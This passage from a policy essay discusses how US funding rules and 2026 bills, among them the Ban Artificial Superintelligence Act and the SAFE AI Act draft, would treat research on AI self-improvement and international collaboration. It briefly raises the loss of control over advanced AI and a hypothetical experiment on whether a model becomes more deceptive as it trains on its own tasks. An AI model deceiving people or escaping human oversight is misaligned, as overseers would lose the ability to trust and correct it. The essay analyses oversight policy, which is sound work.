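List-based bans apply equally to AI safety research, which American and Chinese researchers publish together. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024, had authors at Tsinghua and the University of California, Berkeley. It warned that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, and called for more safety research and stronger government oversight. *AI Alignment*, a long survey of ways to make AI systems act as people intend, came from a team led by Peking University that included researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California.

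Neither paper shows that a ban would have prevented important experiments. One is a policy article and the other a survey, and neither kind of paper needs much grant money. Tsinghua wasn't listed in July 2026. The loss to research would be clearer under the White House budget office's broader proposal, and for projects that need students, computing time and several years of support.

Funders could exempt safety work, just as the pathogen review system that followed the 2014 pause excluded disease surveillance and vaccine production. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests starting with research on shared safety protocols and on ways to verify that each side is keeping an agreement. Funders could approve those topics in advance.

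The exemption would be hard to apply to self-improvement research. Suppose Daniel wants to find out whether a model becomes more deceptive as it trains on its own puzzles. He has to build the training loop to study this, and his code could help someone who only wants a stronger model. A blanket exemption would let him label almost any project as safety research. A reviewer could instead allow the experiment on a small model and ask him to hold back the parts most useful at a larger scale. Any code he held back could then become subject to export controls.

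### Bills that address self-improvement directly

In 2026 some members of Congress proposed going beyond funding rules. The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

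Sanders and Casar's bill would cover universities. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes penalties for any "person or entity", with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what it calls the "corporate death penalty" for organisations. The bill applies regardless of grant funding, and its ban on possession could cover a professor who only downloads a model with the prohibited trait.

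It is less clear which research would count, because the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Absolute Zero automates one step of AI research, writing practice problems, but its small model may not have the capacity to automate the whole process. The Claude agents in Athanor fit the term much better because they made the research decisions. On that reading, the team's offence would be using the agents, and the small model they trained might be legal. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, and the sponsors' statement that today's models can automate research supports that view.

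A Chinese co-author working in Ohio would be subject to the same law as an American. One who stayed in Beijing would be largely beyond US enforcement, though the American partner could still be prosecuted. The sponsors rely on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to address work abroad. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement. It would need to define the term, which the larger bill does not do.

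The SAFE AI Act takes a narrower approach. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, announced their discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

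*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require limits on how fast capabilities grow and "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The activity itself would therefore trigger the draft's rules, and the evaluators would help officials detect breaches in a way that no research security rule does.

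Internal testing matters because a company can use a model for research without releasing it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but a rule that applied only at release could miss a model that a company keeps to train its successor.

The SAFE AI Act draft is aimed at frontier developers, so it would probably leave out a university group training a 7-billion-parameter model, with or without a partner in Beijing. Roll Call's *bipartisan ai draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another draft, from June, that places duties on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue. Some universities take in more than that, but they don't train frontier models. The original FRONTIER Act also scaled its requirements to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill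 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and one sponsor said it focused on a "handful of companies".

Leaving universities out is defensible if the main danger is at the frontier. The bigger problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and it was still a discussion draft as of early December 2026. If METR's estimate held, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in about three years.

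### A minimal award term

A funder that wanted to act sooner could add one condition to its awards. It might read roughly like this:

> The recipient must obtain the funder's approval of a risk plan before using award funds for a project in which an AI system generates its own training tasks or data, changes training code, or trains another system over repeated rounds without human approval of each round.

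The plan would state what the system can change, when people will check it and what result would make them stop. It would also state who receives unpublished code and weights, including any partner abroad. The researcher would make the first assessment, a university committee would review it, and the funder would decide, as under the pathogen policy. The term wouldn't mention China or require anyone to report where a co-author was born.

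Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Athanor would all need a plan, as would many harmless projects in an already large field. The funder could accept a short form for small, familiar experiments and reserve full review for projects where the system can do substantial AI research itself. A threshold based only on computing power would be simpler, but it would miss projects like Athanor, which used very little. The test should also consider the agents running an experiment, since they may be far more capable than the model they train.

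Directive 189 poses a problem because it bars funders from restricting unclassified research without a statute. A funder could answer that it is choosing which projects to support, as it does with pathogen research. Its legal position would be stronger if Congress authorised the term. The funder should also not give itself any power to block publication, because the project would then lose its exemption from the export rules.

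This condition would be triggered by the research itself, unlike any of the funders' present rules. It wouldn't have applied to the Tencent employees who worked on R-Zero with company money, and a professor could avoid it by moving a project to private funding. A stricter version could copy the pathogen order and make universities certify all their work, whoever paid for it. Even that wouldn't cover Anthropic's internal research or a team working alone in Beijing.
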